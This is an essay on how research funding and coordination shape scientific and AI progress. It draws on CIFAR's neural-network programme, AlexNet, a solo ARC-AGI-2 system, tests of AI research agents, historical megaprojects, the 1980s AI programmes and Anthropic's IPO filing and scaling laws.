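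Short grants can discourage risky research, as Mario Capecchi's experience shows. In 1980 NIH reviewers liked two of the projects he proposed but advised him to drop a third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third anyway, and would have lost his funding if it had failed. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007, but people rarely tell the stories of scientists who took similar risks and failed.

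### The Canadian neural-network programme

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity with government and private funding, helped keep neural network research going through its unpopular years. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CIFAR that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because the institute offered him a fellowship. The fellowship let him pursue his research while teaching at the University of Toronto.

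In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. It aimed to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, then use the answers to build machines that learn in similar ways (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Hinton led it for about ten years. Its early members, who included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Max Welling, worked at different universities, and the programme gave them a reason to meet.

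From 2005 it also ran a summer school. The first lasted a week, and the organisers chose its 28 participants by competition. The August 2007 programme, in the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), included Hinton's and Bengio's tutorials on deep networks and lectures on biological vision. At the school, a student who wanted to work on an unfashionable method could meet the people who knew most about it.

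Sandusky gives no budget for the programme, so its results cannot show how much a funder gets for each dollar. CIFAR's money also added to other funding, since the programme's members had salaries and Canada's science and engineering council had supported Hinton's earlier neural-network research there.

Writing for CIFAR in *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'*, Farrow (2019) says that Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, who later shared computing's best-known prize, the Turing Award, "came together" there in 2004. But LeCun had already worked in Hinton's group in Toronto in the late 1980s, and all three were committed to neural networks before the CIFAR programme existed. *Three pioneers in artificial intelligence win Turing Award*, a New York Times story reprinted in Business Daily Africa, more modestly reports that Hinton organised a research community with Canadian backing when neural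 networks could still do little of what people hoped for.

CIFAR's programme probably deserves more credit for keeping people on the subject than for the method that succeeded. Hinton's 2007 tutorials dealt with generative models, which learn to produce data like their examples. The network that won the 2012 image contest used none of that training, relying instead on back-propagation and a layout for images that LeCun and others had developed by the end of the 1980s. Still, the winners came from Hinton's group. In Kitcher's terms, CIFAR helped a neglected method keep its critical mass, and a field with fewer students and teachers might have been slower to try the old method on new hardware.

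### Two graphics cards

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built the 2012 winner, now called AlexNet. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in five to six days, using two consumer graphics cards made for video games. The network was allowed five guesses per test photograph, chosen from a thousand categories. All five were wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best rival entry.

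Three people could do this because others had already paid for most of what they needed. The games industry had made fast parallel processors cheap. A separate academic project had collected and labelled the photographs and let contestants use them. The contest also brought an audience, so people could take the result seriously without a famous employer behind it. Krizhevsky still had to write software that made the two cards work together efficiently, which was difficult but possible for one skilled programmer.

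A small team can no longer expect to build a frontier model from scratch on its own hardware, but it can pay for access to a company's finished model and try to get better results from it than the company does.

### A lone researcher on rented models

Johan Land built a system to solve ARC-AGI-2, the second version of François Chollet's reasoning puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. On 3 February 2026 the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the official test, announced that Land's system had scored 72.9 per cent on puzzles he had never seen, the highest score on its verified leaderboard. GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's best model, had scored 54.2 per cent on its own.

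*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) has a single author, who describes himself as an independent researcher. He developed the paper's system over several months on his own schedule, using AI tools to help write the code and compare designs. He also credits discussions in an online community of people working on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

All the reasoning comes from company models. For a hard puzzle, the system collects 29 candidate answers: 21 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some model runs receive the puzzle as text and some as a picture, while others write a program to solve it. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates and choose two final answers, since the test allows two guesses. If the first few candidates agree, the system skips the rest to save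 money.

Land's contribution was to keep the candidates independent and to choose among them well. On the hardest puzzles, most candidates often agree on the same wrong answer. In his own run on 167 public test grids, the judges found seven correct answers that a majority vote would have missed. He also found that detailed instructions on how to reason made the results worse, because the candidates tended to make the same mistakes. This resembles Kitcher's case for a divided community, though Kitcher's example was chemists and Land used calls to a model.

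Higher spending does not fully explain his lead. His system cost $38.99 per puzzle in the official test, compared with $15.72 for GPT-5.2 Pro, but a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $77.16 and scored only 45.1 per cent.

Money limited what he could learn from the result. A full run on the public puzzles cost about $2,400, and he reports only one, so nobody knows how much the score would vary if he repeated it. He also did not test how much the text, picture and program methods each contributed. That would have taken at least three more runs, each leaving out a different method, for a total of about $7,200, which a corporate lab could easily afford.

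He also depended on the companies that ran the models. In the public run, 84 per cent of his requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of usage limits, timeouts and server errors. For the official test, a privacy setting stopped GPT-5.2 from running and correcting its programs as it worked. The companies can also change or withdraw the models, and then nobody would be able to reproduce his result exactly.

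Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025 and waited seven weeks for the official score. His lead lasted only days. 9to5Google reported in February 2026 that a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent. Land had expected something like this, and points out that his method should also work with stronger models. He published his code, so the companies can use the idea too. A lone researcher can still find a better way to use frontier models, but the companies that build them can quickly surpass the result.

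### Whether AI agents narrow the gap

Small groups are short of engineers as well as compute. An AI agent, a model that can run programs and work through a long task by itself, might do the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, web access, $3,000 of model use and additional credits for graphics processors. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

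The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but they tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as important findings.

The agents' main weakness was poor judgement about what to do next. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They spent less than half of their model budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended accepting either paper. They raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software,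 failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limits but say the papers were unambiguously poor. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

If the result holds, agents are most useful to a small group that already has good judgement but lacks people to write code. Land worked roughly this way, choosing the strategy himself and leaving much of the programming to AI tools. Agents could make more projects feasible for one person, but they would not necessarily narrow the gap with corporate labs, which can use the same agents and pay for many more of them.

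## When a coordinated programme speeds research up

If the United States had set out in 1932 to build an atomic bomb, it would probably not have had one by 1935, however much it spent. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use this example to explain when a large increase in funding makes research much faster. They argue that even a government willing to put 40 per cent of its national income into military uses of nuclear physics would not have known how to spend the money, because the basic science was immature and nobody had broken the problem into parts such as enriching uranium, working the metals and shaping the explosives.

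Levin and Maas use a problem's "surface area" to mean how far researchers can split it into defined sub-problems that many teams can work on at once. When the surface area is small, progress may need a series of theoretical advances, each dependent on the one before, and hiring thousands of people does little to speed it up. Better theory lets researchers define more sub-problems. A field is "on the runway" when researchers understand the problem well enough that a large increase in funding would greatly shorten the time to a solution. For AGI, Levin and Maas have in mind funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A project taking the same share of the American economy would have cost about $80 billion a year when they wrote.

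The history of physics mostly supports them. James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932. The bomb depends on fission, the splitting of a nucleus, and nobody had good evidence of that until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's experiments in Berlin in December 1938. But more money might have brought that discovery forward. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium in 1934 and almost certainly split some of it without noticing. If more people had worked in the field, somebody might have looked at the products more carefully.

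But laboratories in Berlin and Paris did look at them over the next four years, and made much the same mistake as Fermi, because physicists assumed that a neutron could only knock small pieces off a nucleus. Extra teams make a discovery more likely if they make different mistakes. If ten teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the answer in a given year, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. If all ten share a false assumption, they may do little better than one team. Funding can therefore make a theoretical advance more likely, but it can't guarantee one by a particular date.

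### Sequential work and shared work

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a related point about computers in 1967: extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The same reasoning gives a simple formula for a research project:

T = S + P/N

T is the time to finish, in years, S is the work that people must do in sequence, P is the work that teams can share, in team-years, and N is the number of teams. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real project.

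| Project | Time with 10 teams | Time with 100 teams |
|---|---|---|
| S = 8, P = 120 | 20 years | 9.2 years |
| S = 1, P = 127 | 13.7 years | 2.3 years |

Both projects would take a single team 128 years. Increasing the number of teams from ten to a hundred makes the project with eight sequential years go about twice as fast, and the one with a single sequential year go six times as fast. Most of the extra money spent on the project with eight sequential years is wasted, because its funder pays a hundred teams for 9.2 years, or 920 team-years, to get 128 team-years of work.

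The best time to start spending also depends on the theory. Suppose a few theorists could turn the slower project into the faster one with three years of preliminary work. A funder who waited for them and then hired a hundred teams would finish after 5.3 years, nearly four years sooner than a funder who hired everyone at the start. The funder who waited would also pay the hundred teams for only 2.3 years.

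Amdahl's law leaves out the time that coordination takes. If every team adds 0.05 years (about 18 days) to the schedule through meetings, handovers and misunderstandings, the formula becomes T = S + P/N + 0.05N. The project with eight sequential years is then fastest with 49 teams, which take 12.9 years. Adding another 51 teams lengthens it to 14.2 years. If better rules for sharing results cut the delay to 0.01 years per team, a hundred teams take only 10.2 years. A coordinated programme can therefore help in two ways, by paying for more teams and by reducing the delay each team adds.

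### Four programmes that reached their goals

The usual models for a large programme are the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon landings, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The table's costs for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for the US Congress. The genome figure comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), and the collider figure comes from CERN, the European laboratory that runs it.

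| Programme | Goal | Theory at the start | Cost | Dates | Measure of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A working atomic bomb | Physicists understood fission and the main properties of the nucleus | $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) | 1942–1946, first test in 1945 | Uranium and plutonium produced, then a test explosion |
| Apollo | People on the Moon and safely back | The physics was old, but much of the engineering was untried | $19.4 billion ($98 billion in 2008 dollars) | 1960–1973, first landing in 1969 | Test flights, then a landing |
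| Human Genome Project | The order of the chemical letters in human DNA | A sequencing method existed but was slow and expensive | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | 1990–2003 | Share of the letters read, gaps and errors |
| Large Hadron Collider | Proton collisions energetic enough to test theories of matter | The theory predicted a particle to look for | 6.5 billion Swiss francs to build, including CERN's share of the detectors and computing | Approved in 1994, first beam in 2008 | Magnets and beams that met their targets, then collisions |

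By 1942 physicists had done about half a century of atomic and nuclear research, and the bomb needed very little more research, as Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. The remaining problems were difficult but clear. Engineers had to separate the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction from the common form, manufacture plutonium, and find a way to detonate the bomb. The budget reflects this. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, about 80 per cent of the money went to the production sites and 4 per cent to the design laboratory at Los Alamos.

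The managers could not tell whether uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce, so they built plants for both. Kitcher's divided community hedges in the same way, but here the managers chose the split and could fully fund both methods.

The Manhattan Project was ready to launch, but its cost was still hard to predict. Stine gives an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, around a fifteenth of what the project eventually spent. Few peacetime programmes could survive such an error. The Manhattan Project did partly because the War Department discouraged members of Congress from asking what the money was for.

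Germany also had excellent physicists, and its scientists had discovered fission. Wellerstein notes that Germany explored the idea of a bomb but never committed the people or resources to build one. By the end of the war it was nowhere near a working weapon. The Allies' spending therefore probably made a large difference, though Germany had also lost many of its best scientists to emigration.

Stine compares Apollo with the US energy technology programme that followed the 1973 oil crisis. Between 1975 and 1980 the government spent about $7 billion a year on it in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's yearly average, but most observers consider the results less successful. Apollo's goal was specific enough that anyone with a television could see when NASA reached it. The energy programme was supposed to provide secure supplies, competitive prices and less pollution, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

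The energy programme also needed buyers. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* say that the Manhattan Project and Apollo served a single government customer, while new energy technology succeeds only if many firms and households adopt it. When oil became cheap again in the 1980s, the case for expensive substitutes weakened, however well they worked. An AI programme can aim for a machine that passes a particular test or for one that companies find worth using, but its managers have much less control over whether it achieves the second goal.

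Particle physicists needed a coordinated programme less to speed up existing research than to run an experiment that nobody could otherwise have done. A thousand groups with small accelerators cannot reproduce the collisions of one large machine. Scientists began thinking about the collider in the early 1980s, and CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* dates its approval to December 1994. By then a ten-metre prototype of its magnets had reached a field of 8.73 tesla, well over 100,000 times the Earth's, so one of the hardest parts of the design had already passed a test. In 2012 the collider's physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that follows from a 1964 theory.

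### How the genome project shared out the work

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, and the work of reading it is unusually easy to divide. Two centres can read different stretches without waiting for each other, and any competent laboratory can check the result. But in 1990 the work was not ready to be split among a hundred teams, because sequencing machines could read only short fragments, and without a map of landmarks along each chromosome nobody knew where a fragment belonged.

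The project therefore spent its first years on maps, better sequencing technology and the smaller genomes of organisms such as yeast and a nematode worm. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that in February 1996, more than five years after the start, 99 per cent of the human genome was still unsequenced. By June 2000 the participants had a draft of 90 per cent of it. Judged only by the share of the genome sequenced, the project would have seemed to be failing in 1996.

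The Human Genome Project's funders set five-year goals for the maps and the technology, and revised the first plan in 1993 because progress had been unexpectedly fast, according to the US Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. Spending rose as the work became easier to share. The combined American budget was $87 million in 1990, $243 million in 1996 and $437 million in 2003, by Department of Energy figures. This rise was much gentler than the Manhattan Project's, and it avoided paying a large sequencing workforce before there were maps to work from.

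The Human Genome Project's work divided naturally by chromosome. Twenty centres in six countries took part, but five of them, in Britain and the United States, did most of the sequencing. The largest British centre, now the Wellcome Sanger Institute, sequenced almost a third of the genome, including all or part of chromosomes 1, 6, 9, 10, 11, 13, 20, 22 and X, according to yourgenome's *Who was involved in the Human Genome Project?*.

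The division was much less orderly at first. In the early 1990s, groups often mapped overlapping stretches of the genome with incompatible methods, and competition to find disease genes made some of them reluctant to share. An administrator remembered a meeting where people spent a few days at computers, with pieces of paper on the walls around them, writing up what they had found. At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, participants agreed to set up a website where each centre would announce which parts it planned to map or sequence.

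They also agreed to release their data daily. Since 1992, American funders had required grant holders to deposit maps and sequences in public databases within six months. In Bermuda, two worm researchers, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, proposed immediate release, which their own field had used to check quality and track progress. Guyer's *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence* describes a later form of the rule, under which centres were to release unfinished assemblies of one to two thousand letters within 24 hours of producing them.

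Some participants objected that this would fill the databases with errors, and one asked what harm another week would do. Rapid release meant publishing unfinished work, but it let centres compare overlapping stretches, find mistakes and see what others had already done. It also made genes harder to patent, which several supporters wanted. In terms of the formula above, it reduced the burden that each additional centre placed on the rest.

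The rule held partly through persuasion and partly because of who paid. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing, so other countries had to accept their terms to stay in, as Maxson Jones and colleagues point out. Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to national policies on access to publicly funded data. The organisers also revised the rules between 1998 and 2003 to protect researchers, whose careers depended on the data they released, from being beaten to their own journal articles.

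The project finished two and a half years early and about $300 million under its projected cost. Its sequence covered 92 per cent of the genome with fewer than 400 gaps, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, and other researchers filled the rest only in 2022. Coordination does not fully explain the speed, since a private company, Celera, was racing to sequence the same genome from 1998. But the daily release rule was in place before that race began, and the project had already had a good record on its intermediate goals for years.

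### Three AI programmes of the 1980s

Japan, the United States and Britain all started large computing programmes in the early 1980s in which AI was central. Expert systems were attracting money, and many people expected that machines with enough rules and computing power would soon handle tasks that needed human judgement.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The four earlier generations of computers were based on valves, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The new machines were supposed to reason with knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. The ministry set up a central institute, ICOT, and Japanese electronics firms lent it researchers. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff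 at about 100 young engineers.

ICOT committed to logic programming, a form of symbolic AI in which the computer works out what follows from a programmer's facts and rules. For example, given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent and the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, it can infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. A computer can often follow several chains of inference at once, so the institute designed machines with many processors and a language to program them.

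The project delivered much of this. ICOT built working sequential and parallel inference machines, and Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for hardware and software and that parallel processing brought enormous gains. But faster inference did not give the machines the everyday knowledge they needed to understand language. People still had to write that knowledge down as rules, and nobody knew how to do this for the ordinary world. ICOT had divided the problem of building a fast logic machine into parts, but had not done the same for the problem of intelligence. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations were improving so quickly that customers had little reason to buy special hardware.

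The project was due to last ten years, and the government closed it in March 1993 after an extra year of work. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, date its completion to March 1995, which includes a two-year follow-on. They reject the common criticism that it produced no commercial success, arguing that its main purpose was basic research for the international community and not Japan's competitiveness. That is a fair answer to a complaint about sales, but it doesn't explain why the machines fell so far short of the technical ambitions.

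In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven valued the plan itself most. Its organisers had gathered Japan's leading experts, collected information from abroad, built a consensus and passed the result to industry. He considered the ten-year plan as relevant at the end as it had been in 1982, which implies that much of its work was still undone. The consensus may also have been a weakness, because it committed the programme to one method before anyone had evidence that the method would be enough.

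Several of the evaluators knew ICOT well. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, says he visited it in 1987 and then spent a year there on a joint American and Japanese grant. These evaluators understood the technical work better than most outsiders, but they were also likely to judge it by the standards of the logic programming community, which had benefited greatly from the project.

DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. It spent about $100 million a year on the programme until 1993, according to Levin and Maas. The work centred on three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. All three required advances in vision, language and reasoning that would have been useful far more widely, but Levin and Maas are still generous in describing the programme's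 goal as what people would now call AGI.

The plan connected every level of the technology. New chips would make faster parallel computers possible, those computers would run better vision and reasoning software, and the software would run the vehicle and the other applications. This was meant to let many teams work at once, but the vehicle team could not wait years for computers and vision software that other contractors were still inventing, so it used what was available. The plan also set target dates, without engineering estimates, for advances that nobody yet knew how to make.

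The vehicle learned to follow roads, slowly and in favourable conditions, before DARPA ended that work in the late 1980s. The initiative also supported useful parallel computers and improvements in speech recognition and planning software. After 1987, a new head of DARPA's computing office cut AI funding, and the programme moved towards high-performance computing, where builders could measure progress in calculations per second. Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA mistakenly believed the field was ready for a large coordinated effort to reach its goal.

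Britain's Alvey programme, which began in 1983, had a budget of £350 million over five years. The government provided about £200 million and industry was to supply the rest. The programme was named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who chaired the committee that recommended it. It covered chip design, software engineering, knowledge-based systems (the British term for expert systems and similar systems) and how people interact with computers. Companies generally had to partner with each other and with universities to get the money.

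Those partnerships were probably Alvey's main achievement. The programme brought together firms and academics who had rarely worked with each other, and gave many young researchers their start. But it did not achieve its larger aim of making the British computer industry competitive. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer manufacturer. Alvey mostly paid for research that was still some way from a product, while the industry's problems included small markets, too little investment and strong foreign competitors. Even successful research could not have solved those problems.

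### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project, a later European programme, had better computers and more money than any of these, but its scientists disagreed about what it should do. The European Commission selected it in 2013 for a planned ten years and about €1 billion. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, had promoted it as a way to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. The project would collect data about brain cells and their connections, build a model from the data, and use the model to study disease and design new kinds of computer.

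Many neuroscientists thought this was premature. They did not know which details of a cell matter to thought, so a model with billions of cells could still omit something essential. They also had no agreed test for whether a simulation was correct. In 2014 the project's leaders removed research on cognition from its core plan, and hundreds of scientists signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow aims and management and threatened a boycott. In 2015 mediators largely agreed with the critics, and the project replaced its leadership structure.

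The brain project then concentrated on shared tools, including detailed brain atlases, simulation software and a network that gives researchers access to data and computers. By its end in 2023 it had spent about €600 million and had not simulated a human brain. The genome project had also faced deep scepticism, but its critics mostly doubted that it was affordable or worthwhile, and they agreed on what a finished sequence would look like. A funder can overcome doubts of that kind with results. The brain project's critics denied that its milestones led to the goal, so its managers could not have settled the dispute by meeting them.

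### What the famous cases leave out

Levin and Maas argue that AGI will probably have a runway because the most comparable precedents did. They name the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the genome project, the Large Hadron Collider and LIGO, a pair of observatories that detected gravitational waves. All five succeeded through large-scale engineering. But these projects are known as precedents because they succeeded, so we can learn little from them about how often such programmes succeed. The list would also exclude any problem that needed one more idea and little engineering.

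It is easy to find coordinated programmes that failed. In the 1980s President Reagan supported the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator larger than CERN's. Congress cancelled it in 1993, when its expected cost had reached about $12 billion, according to Martin and Halina. It relied on essentially the same physics as the Large Hadron Collider, so good theory and a clear goal are not enough if the money stops, and funders are quicker to stop paying in peacetime. Wellerstein adds the War on Cancer, which looks like a failure because cancer still kills so many people, although doctors can now treat many kinds. He finds that people call for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for purposes including nutritional supplements, but mention the cancer programme far less.

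Levin and Maas accept that governments may start crash programmes too early, but argue that even if nine out of ten were premature, the tenth would make the possibility worth taking seriously. This is a good reason for other countries to watch for such programmes, but a weaker reason for a government to start one, since it would have to weigh the cost of nine failures and the other research that money could have funded.

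All three AI programmes of the 1980s and the brain project trained people and built tools, and supporters of these failed programmes often cite this in their defence. But almost any large research budget does the same, even one divided into small grants. To show that coordination was worthwhile, supporters would have to show that the programmes did more of this than the same money would have done otherwise, and no one can observe that alternative. The defence is most convincing for things that small groups would have struggled to provide, such as experimental parallel computers or Alvey's links between companies and universities.

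It also leaves out the research a programme may discourage. The Fifth Generation project trained many Japanese engineers in logic programming while small groups elsewhere were making back-propagation work. A programme that draws a country's best researchers to one method gives up Kitcher's hedge of spreading them across several. That matters little when the method is sound, as with genome sequencing, but a great deal when nobody knows whether it is.

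### How to recognise a runway

Levin and Maas suggest several signs that a field is ready for a coordinated programme, which could help governments avoid starting some too early. Researchers should be able to list sub-problems whose solutions would together achieve the goal. They should also be able to estimate how performance changes with training time, data and compute, so that a funder can predict the effect of adding more of each. It helps if progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent, because extra funding increases the number of computers more reliably than the number of good ideas. It also helps if each bottleneck has several possible solutions and experiments give quick results, so that one failed approach doesn't delay everything else.

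The AI programmes of the 1980s would have done badly on most of these tests. ICOT could estimate how many inferences per second a new machine would perform, but it had no measurements relating that speed to the ability to understand a sentence. A DARPA contractor who wanted to know whether better vision software would make the vehicle reliable had to build the software and drive the vehicle with it. The genome project did well on these tests by the mid-1990s, because its managers knew roughly what each additional million letters of DNA would cost to sequence.

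In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AGI research had most likely not yet reached the runway. They took seriously the possibility that it had, and that larger versions of existing language models would be enough to produce AGI. They also allowed that there might never be a runway, if existing technology lacked only a single cheap discovery. Much of their evidence came from how much companies were investing. No AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Levin and Maas reasoned that these companies would have invested far more if anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach.

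Companies have since done that. By Levin and Maas's test, this is evidence that people with inside information believe more spending now produces progress. Their assumption that only a few of the richest states could afford a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project now looks wrong. But large spending only shows what the spenders believe, and DARPA and the Japanese ministry believed the same in the 1980s. A better test is whether each increase in spending produces about the improvement its planners forecast, which the planners of the 1980s could not check until years of work were over.

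## How corporate labs turn capital into research

A corporate lab raises money, rents computers and hires researchers, who try out ideas on small models. Managers put the best ideas into one large training run, which also lets the lab test its planners' forecasts. The company then sells access to the finished model and uses the revenue, along with the promise of a better model, to raise more money.

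For years outsiders had to estimate frontier labs' finances from leaks. In October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers, filed the prospectus that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gave outsiders by far their best view yet of a frontier lab's accounts.

### What a lab buys

The figures below come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). The last two rows are the outlet's own estimates.

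| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In 2026, about two thirds of Anthropic's compute went to building new models and to its staff's use of Claude, while only about a quarter went to serving paying customers.

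Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to filing figures cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It needs large reserves partly because it orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead. Tom's Hardware added up the contracts named in the filing and got roughly $800 billion. Some of them run until 2036 and Anthropic can leave few of them early, so its managers have to decide now whether larger models will be worth having in the 2030s.

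### Predicting a large run from small ones

The final training run for a leading model can last more than 100 days. A manager who approves one wants some assurance about the result, and a scaling law provides it. This is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022:

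L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The rest of the loss comes from the model's limited size and the limited data. A and B set the size of these two parts, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Compute enters the formula through N and D, because training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations.

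Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, none with much more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula to the results. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies these values to four models, each with ten times the parameters and data of the one before, and so a hundred times the compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (first model = 1) | Predicted loss | Loss above the minimum |
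|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.58 | 0.89 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable loss. On a geometric average, the smallest model gives the correct next token a probability of about 8 per cent, and the largest gives it about 17 per cent. The improvement is regular enough to plan by, but it becomes extremely expensive. Cheaper chips and better methods offset some of the expense, but keeping up the recent growth in compute still takes exponentially increasing amounts of capital. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examines this problem in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and concludes from Anthropic's example that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

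Managers can use the formula to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more data. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, and 1.94 for a model a quarter of the size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes only slightly more compute. DeepMind trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it scored 67.5 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher.

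Labs can also use scaling laws to choose between ideas. A researcher with a new training method can train one series of small models with it and another without it, then fit a curve to the loss of each series. If the curve for the new method is lower and the gap does not close as the models grow, the method is a good candidate for the large run. Dozens of teams can do this at once, and their managers can compare the results because every team reports the same quantity.

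A scaling law lets a lab's managers estimate roughly what extra compute will add, at least for the method they already use. Researchers who worked on neural networks in the 1970s had nothing like this. Kitcher's imaginary chemists had similar knowledge about people, since they knew roughly how much each extra person would add to a method's chance of success, which real scientists seldom know. A scaling law also meets one of Levin and Maas's conditions for a runway, that planners can estimate what more compute will achieve.

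These forecasts can work over a very wide range of compute. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the constants in DeepMind's fit are less certain than they look. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and got different constants, with a minimum loss of 1.82 instead of 1.69. With their values, the trillion-parameter model in the table would reach 1.88 and have almost no avoidable loss left.

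A manager also has to guess what a lower loss is worth. A fall from 1.91 to 1.80 means that a model predicts text better, but nobody can tell from this whether the model can repair a large program or how much a customer would pay for it. The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Labs then train models further by rewarding correct answers on tasks such as programming and mathematics, and they have to measure the returns from this later training separately.

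### Turning a model into more capital

Demand is harder to forecast than a model's loss. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The company had fixed most of its compute costs long before, so when demand exceeded its forecast, revenue grew with little extra spending on compute.

A lab can also move from profit to loss while its revenue grows. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Revenue rose by 47 per cent to $16.96 billion, but that was only about $1.70 for each dollar spent on compute. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became an operating loss of $567 million in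 the third.

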